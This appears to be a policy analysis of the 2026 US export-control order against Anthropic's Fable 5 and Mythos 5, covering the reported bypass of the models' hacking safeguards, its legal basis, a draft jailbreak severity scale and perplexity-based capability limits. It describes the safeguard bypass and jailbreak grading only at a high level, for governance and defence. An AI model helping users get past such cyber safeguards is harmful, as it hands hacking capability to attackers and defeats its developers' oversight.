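The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing, had told Anthropic about the problem first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

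The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" to give foreign nationals access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

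Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans, whom the directive did not restrict. Anthropic did this because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online.

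### Restoration and Anthropic's commitments

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build them.

The government eased the restriction on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export control term for the danger that an item will reach someone other than the approved user. He now judged the safeguards appropriate for certain trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according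 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government first restored the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known organisations more than classifiers. The developers' own programmes for vetted users follow the same reasoning.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other organisations should get Mythos 5.

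Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments to the government:

- Anthropic will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test its fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
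- It will work with officials and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

These commitments extend cooperation that Anthropic says began nearly two years earlier. The first resembles the voluntary process in the executive order. None of them is a promise that safeguards cannot be bypassed. If press accounts of the talks are right, the government settled for much less than it had demanded.

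### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It tested other models on the flaws described in their report and found that several weaker ones could identify them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

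If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese model that US officials could not switch off. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had previously run White House AI policy, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5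 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that Sacks found Anthropic's response inconsistent with its reputation for safety, since the company had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In his view, a bypass that let someone operate such a weapon was serious almost by definition.

Senior White House officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access while it fixed the problem.

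Part of the disagreement is over how to judge a minor bypass. Anthropic assessed the help that the researchers had actually obtained. Officials also had reason to worry about what a later bypass might unlock, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than any other model. The same weakness in safeguards could therefore matter more for Fable 5 than for Haiku. An administration official gave Axios a similar reason for not restricting competitors, saying that their models fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

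But one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a much worse one is close to being found. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from the dangerous abilities. It said the Amazon researchers had reached only this safety margin. The gap between Mythos and its competitors may also have been smaller than officials thought, since GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in the spring.

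Officials have published much less evidence than Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, which they may have formed after the order, but it is still hard to reconcile with an emergency recall.

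The government may also have had other motives. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, but Sacks denied that the restriction had anything to do with that dispute.

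Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to its intended users. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models in July and found that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of the other two broke cheaply, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

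### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter to one company, and it cited two provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both and finds that the order fits the first poorly.

That provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, covers exports for military intelligence in a specific group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals except US permanent residents, so a British hospital administrator using Fable 5 to write software needed a licence, as a Chinese intelligence officer did. He did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

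The second provision, section 4817's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, suits a worldwide restriction better because it is not limited to military intelligence. But on 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the section's consultation and public-notice process before treating the models as emerging technology. They also asked whether openly available models had the same ability and what would lead the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that an is-informed letter did not require one.

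Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak because the company had sold access to the models but never made the weights public.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

Even if the government has the authority to control Fable 5, it can require an export licence only for an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

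| What is controlled | Who receives it | How well the EAR fit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who work with them directly | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers | Users who get help with controlled items | Arguably, if an answer contains controlled technology |
| Any use of the running model | Every customer | Poorly, since remote use of software has not traditionally been an export |

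The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would have affected some foreign employees but no ordinary users. It might also have barred researchers Anthropic needed to fix the bypass.

To restrict customers inside the United States, the government had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only when technology or source code is released. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. The government faces a similar difficulty with customers abroad, because the weights never leave the country.

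In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House would probably not have seen a need for the bill if the law already covered such use.

The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Harvard Law Review expects officials to argue that access amounts to a release because enough answers can transfer some of the model's abilities. But the distillation that Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of took millions of exchanges, so this argument would support limits on bulk use or on particular companies better than a ban on every foreign customer.

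The EAR's treatment of ordinary software also counts against the distillation argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can reconstruct something like the source from object code, but slowly and with poor results. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports, so giving it to someone is not a release. Harvard Law Review reasons that answering someone's questions should likewise not count as a release just because they could use the answers for distillation.

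The comparison with object code is strong for foreigners in the United States, because a Fable 5 user gets only answers rather than the whole working program. It is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Anthropic would also need to argue that it sells those customers a service and sends them no software.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using certain items, among other things. Some hacking tools are controlled, so instructions for building one might qualify. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the problem of whether anyone received the model.

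But Lutnick's letter, which named the two models, did not specify any kind of answer or identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Most of what Fable 5 writes is unrelated to such items. To justify banning all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the controlled answers, so the legal argument again depends on the dispute over the bypass. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet given are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

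Other laws might not have worked better. ECCN 4E091, the export classification for model weights, was not being enforced and would not have restricted access to hosted models. The Treasury can use sanctions to restrict some cloud services, as it has with Russia, but Congress has barred it from restricting "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, when the government had not disclosed its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and its provisions gave critics more to object to than the general framework had. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, then told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Harvard Law Review, also writing after the letter's publication, called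 the legal backing novel and uncertain.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order and said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

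Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short restriction is hard to challenge because it can do its damage in days and end before a judge rules.

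BIS can therefore threaten to use the same method again. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Someone familiar with the June events had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners the government had approved. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

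Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials are trying to use laws written for transfers of things to govern access to a capability. Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had proposed letting officials block a model if outside testing found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

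### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued over a bypass without an agreed way to rate its severity. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

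| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models or ordinary tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work turns the jailbreak into an attack | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
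| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first criterion, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak could give a professional hacker valuable help but take a specialist in language models days to use.

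Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak starts at CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy and well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbroken model that did would have scored highly. A model that found it today would score zero because every scanner detects it. The score depends on what other tools are available, and developers make a similar comparison when they judge a new open-weight model against its rivals.

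Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could do everything in the report, so the Amazon finding would probably have started at CJS-0. The scale might not have persuaded officials in June. They could have disputed the tests, or accepted them and still feared that someone would find a worse bypass, since the scale mainly rates what a jailbreak has already unlocked. But they would at least have had to say which objection they had.

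On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had taken up the idea and proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. The rating closely resembles Anthropic's draft and grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. If developers adopt it, they will be able to compare jailbreaks on the same scale, but the Forum cannot stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model over a jailbreak with a low score.

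## Where developers' criteria and export controls agree and differ

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials feared the same hacking ability that had led developers to limit access to their own models. But developers try to judge how much harm a release could do, while export controls govern transfers of particular items to foreign countries and foreign people.

### Six questions

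| Question | Developers | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| What do they judge? | A model together with its safeguards and its likely users | The transfer of an item, such as a chip or a file of weights; in June 2026, access to a hosted model |
| How do they measure it? | Capability tests, then judgement | Usually a technical specification, though a letter to one company needs none |
| Whom do they fear? | Anyone, including Americans | Foreign states, and foreigners who might pass an item on |
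| How do existing alternatives count? | As marginal risk | As foreign availability |
| How do they treat publication? | As the widest release, and an irreversible one | As a reason to end control, with some exceptions |
| Who can appeal or audit? | Users can appeal only to the company; outside evaluators see what it lets them see | Exporters can appeal within the Commerce Department; courts have a narrow role |

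An entry on the control list would apply equally to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they have the same weights. Anthropic treats them as different products because it considers what a customer can get each one to do. Reddie expects regulators to start considering use as well, by asking who may use a model and for what purpose. Companies would then have to monitor their users and judge their intentions for the government, and he warns that the companies' commercial incentives may not match public aims.

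Export controls and developers' criteria are also aimed at different people. Lutnick's letter relied partly on rules about foreign military intelligence, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the public record on the models' hacking skills gave that concern a factual basis. But a ransomware gang in the United States does not need an export licence to use an American model. Developers' thresholds for biological weapons are mostly about people with modest skills or means, wherever they live. A foreign intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so a model that greatly increases an amateur's abilities may help the service much less.

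Outsiders have little chance to contest a decision in either system. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns away can only ask Anthropic again. An exporter can appeal a licensing decision to the official who runs BIS, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies.

Developers are becoming somewhat easier to audit. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Lutnick's letter had the force of law but contained no evidence for anyone to audit.

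### Five cases

The table applies both systems to one example of each kind of model. The last column describes 4E091, the entry for closed weights. BIS never enforced this entry and deleted it in November 2026.

| Case | What the developer did | US export law in December 2026 | 4E091, if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with strong hacking ability: Mythos 5 | Vetted the users and sold the public a version with more safeguards | No entry for the weights; hosted use has not traditionally been an export, though BIS controlled it for 18 days | Would cover the weights above 10²⁶ training operations, but not hosted use |
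| Small specialised cyber model: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Limited it to governments and trusted partners | No entry for the weights as such; controls on intrusion software might apply to a model built to create exploits | Would depend on training operations, whatever its hacking skill |
| Open-weight language model: gpt-oss-120b | Tested a deliberately dangerous version, then published the weights | Outside the EAR once published | Would not cover it |
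| Biological design model: Evo 2 | Left some viruses out of the training data, then published the weights | Outside the EAR once published | Would not cover it, and a closed version would fall far below the limit |
| Voice cloner: Voice Engine | Limited it to a few partners | No entry for the weights | Would cover it only above 10²⁶ operations |

Anthropic can control each request to Mythos 5, but export law is easiest to apply to the model's weights, which customers never receive. OpenAI did its most careful work on gpt-oss before publishing it, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not regulate the decision to publish.

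Export controls and frontier safety frameworks nearly agree on the voice cloner, which falls largely outside both. Impersonation has little military use, and its harms are smaller than the enormous ones the frameworks cover. OpenAI restricted Voice Engine based on a separate judgement about fraud and elections, and companies that judged differently sold the same ability.

### A limit that misses small models

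Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Evo 2 show the main weakness of defining a dangerous model by its training computation. Google restricted its model because of the skill it gained from specialised training, which may account for only a small share of the total computation. Training Evo 2 took about a fiftieth of the old limit.

If BIS had set its limit low enough to cover a closed version of Evo 2, the limit would also have covered many ordinary closed chatbots, because training a chatbot with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as training Evo 2. A separate limit for models trained mainly on biological data, like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, avoids that problem. But it requires officials to list the dangerous fields in advance, and a general model with some extra training in hacking would not fit neatly into any of the categories.

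Developers avoid this error by testing for the dangerous skill itself, but a test score is harder to use as a legal limit than a count of training operations, which an exporter can take from its own records. Two competent teams can get different hacking scores for the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts. A legal limit based on such a score would need rules for these choices, and the rules would have to change as models improved.

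### Why publication ends control

Developers conclude that publishing weights calls for the most caution because nobody can recall them afterwards. Export law excludes published material from its controls for the same reason, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download achieves very little. Harvard Law Review also traces this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

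Each position makes sense on its own, but together they leave a gap. Read literally, the exclusion would have allowed Anthropic to end the June licence requirement by publishing Fable 5's weights, which neither side would have wanted.

Applying export controls to open weights would not fully solve the problem either. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the open access that makes these models valuable, and that such controls do little about misuse at home. The controls would in effect turn every open-weight model they covered into a restricted one. That might be right for a few very dangerous models, but officials would need a way to identify them.

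### What other people can already get

Developers estimate marginal risk by comparing a model with the tools attackers already have. Officials make a similar comparison when they consider foreign availability. For items controlled for national security, Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets a formal test: a foreign source must offer something of comparable quality, the country in question must be able to get it, and the supply must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. The supply condition hardly matters for model weights, because a buyer with one copy can make unlimited copies.

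Suppose an American company has a closed model that scores 80 on a hacking test. The best American open-weight model scores 70, and the best Chinese open-weight model scores 60. A Chinese military laboratory has a private model that scores 78.

| Decision | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The company considers publishing its model | Best open-weight model from anywhere: 70 | 10 |
| Officials consider exports to the Chinese military | Its own private model: 78 | 2 |
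| Officials consider exports to a country with no strong model of its own | Best foreign model it can get: 60 | 20 |

The company would be right to worry about publishing, but a control aimed only at the Chinese military would achieve almost nothing. The last row overstates what a control could do, because buyers in that country can also download the American model that scores 70. Export control 4E091 avoided this mistake because its rising minimum counted published models from any country. This made it closer to developers' marginal-risk reasoning on this point than to the traditional test.

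The comparisons also have different purposes, since a developer wants to know how much danger its release would add, while an official wants to know whether a control would deny anyone access or merely cost American companies sales. Neither comparison sets a maximum level of danger. If several countries develop models that can shut down a power grid, releasing another adds little risk and restricting its export achieves little, even though the world has become much less safe.

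*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the end of the June order showed how hard it was to restrict a model while others offered comparable abilities. An essay in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The June events only partly support these arguments. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after Lutnick's letter, but CAISI rated its hacking ability about equal to Claude Opus 4.6's and well below Mythos 5's. GLM-5.2 could therefore replace the modest help described in Amazon's report, but not the abilities that officials feared a worse bypass would unlock. The government lifted the order after Anthropic had added a classifier and made several commitments, and either step may have mattered more than the competition.

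### Controlling something other than published weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the steps where a government can stop or slow someone. Officials and other writers have suggested several such chokepoints.

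BIS has gone furthest in controlling computing power, most recently with its November rule on remote access to chips. These controls can slow a foreign developer that wants to train a large model or serve one to millions of people, but they do little to stop a criminal from running a small model on their own computer.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments combine limits on training computation with formal control over who can use a running model, because people will get around any single control. Access controls would cover customers of a hosted service such as Fable 5 and would fit well with developers' own vetting programmes. But BIS may first need new authority, which the pending Remote Access Security Act would provide.

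Officials could also focus on what a model produces. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the debate over chips and weights has obscured the fact that export controls also apply to models' answers. If an American uses a downloaded model at home to produce a controlled design for a weapon part and emails it to a buyer abroad, that email can be an export, even though the model itself is outside the EAR. Controlling outputs targets the harm more directly than controlling weights. In practice, it helps mainly with hosted models, because developers cannot see what people ask a downloaded one. It also does not cover answers that only repeat published material.

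A government can also act against the developer. In July 2026, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Lawfare reported. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American items without a licence. Listing Moonshot could cut off its supplies, but it could not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Because the complaint was about copying, a listing on those grounds would not depend on how dangerous the model was.

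The machines that make DNA are a physical chokepoint in biology, and governments already control some of them. But badly targeted rules can backfire. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of them. For instance, a company might need a licence before a foreign scientist on its safety team could see a model's most worrying answers, which would make it harder to test for them.

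None of these controls requires a developer to weigh the risks before publishing a model. In August, Tech Policy Press published an article opposing a ban on open models but calling for their developers to have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models would. That duty would apply to American developers before publication, when it matters most, but it would not bind the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba.

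### Weights and free speech

If Congress required a licence to publish weights, courts would have to decide how far the First Amendment protects them. One Lawfare essay argues that weights are not speech because they work only as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other. Another calls language models "pure speech" because they are models of human expression, but assumes that a model of protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data gets. On that view, the government might find it easier to require a licence for a model like Evo 2 than for an open-weight chatbot.

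In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This precaution is sensible because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after companies had begun to rely on it.

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such protections. Decisions had to be quick, a judge had to review them promptly, and the censor had to go to court and prove the case. The appeals panel that sided with the publisher of encryption code in 1999 objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Lutnick's letter would do poorly by these standards because it took effect at once, gave no reasons, and left Anthropic or its customers to find a way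 to challenge it in court.

A deadline for officials seems practical, since CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai published it, and the June executive order already envisages up to 30 days of early access. The requirement for a definite standard is harder to meet. A rule against publishing models that are "too dangerous" would give officials much the same discretion that the judges objected to in 1999. A precise limit on the number of operations used to train a model would satisfy a judge more easily, but it would miss the small models.

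### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three substantial bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In most respects, the bills would put criteria like those developers use into law, because officials would judge a model by what it can do rather than where it is being sent.

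| Bill | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

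The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that only a company's own staff use, which export controls reach only through foreign employees. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. However, most of it, apart from the power to issue emergency halting orders, would take effect only after 18 months, which in 2026 was enough time for several generations of models.

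A power to block releases could close the gap over publication, because the government could use it before an American company posted its weights, but it could not stop a foreign company from posting its own. These bills might also miss some small specialised models if they apply only to frontier ones. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is easy to check, but a university group that builds a hazardous biological model would probably escape the main duties.

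The administration already has a licensing system in practice, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely formalise it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the framework behind that system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Developers' own policies are easier to examine. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allied organisations asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits, because companies choose how much to disclose when disclosure is voluntary.

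Anthropic's position on such laws has been mixed. When it shut off Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

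### A limit based on perplexity

A law that limits how fast capabilities grow needs a way to measure them. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average penalty for the tokens that actually come next:

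log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the result. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

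Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them as log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

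Perplexity has an advantage over a count of training operations because it usually reflects improvements in training methods. A company that discovers a better method can build a stronger model with the same number of operations, and that model will usually have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who preferred perplexity for this reason.

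Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 2,600. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 1,700, its log-perplexity is 1.53 and its perplexity is about 4.6. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

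In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models are rewarded for good results on tasks such as programming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

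Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily game the limit by changing its training in a way that raises the model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Its loss would be very high on every Z in the test text. If one character in 1,000 were a Z and each added an extra 20 to the total loss, the average per character would rise by 0.02. That is a large change for a limit meant to distinguish 0.68 from 0.70, though the model would be about as good at hacking as before.

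His remaining objection is that companies restricted in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, such a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Companies might also improve their other methods faster once pretraining was off limits.

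Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do some good. They consider perplexity too easy to game, but harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a definite number. Across the whole range of measures, those that are easier to check tend to be less closely related to danger. The number of training operations is the easiest to check and the weakest indicator of danger. Perplexity is somewhat closer to ability, but only for general language models, since a score for predicting English text doesn't measure how well Evo 2 writes DNA or a voice cloner imitates a stranger. Hacking and biology tests come closer to measuring the harm itself, but their results depend heavily on who runs them and how.

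Kaplan would use loss alongside measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These three measures are better guides to danger than loss, but Anthropic has already had to redefine its threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research more than once.
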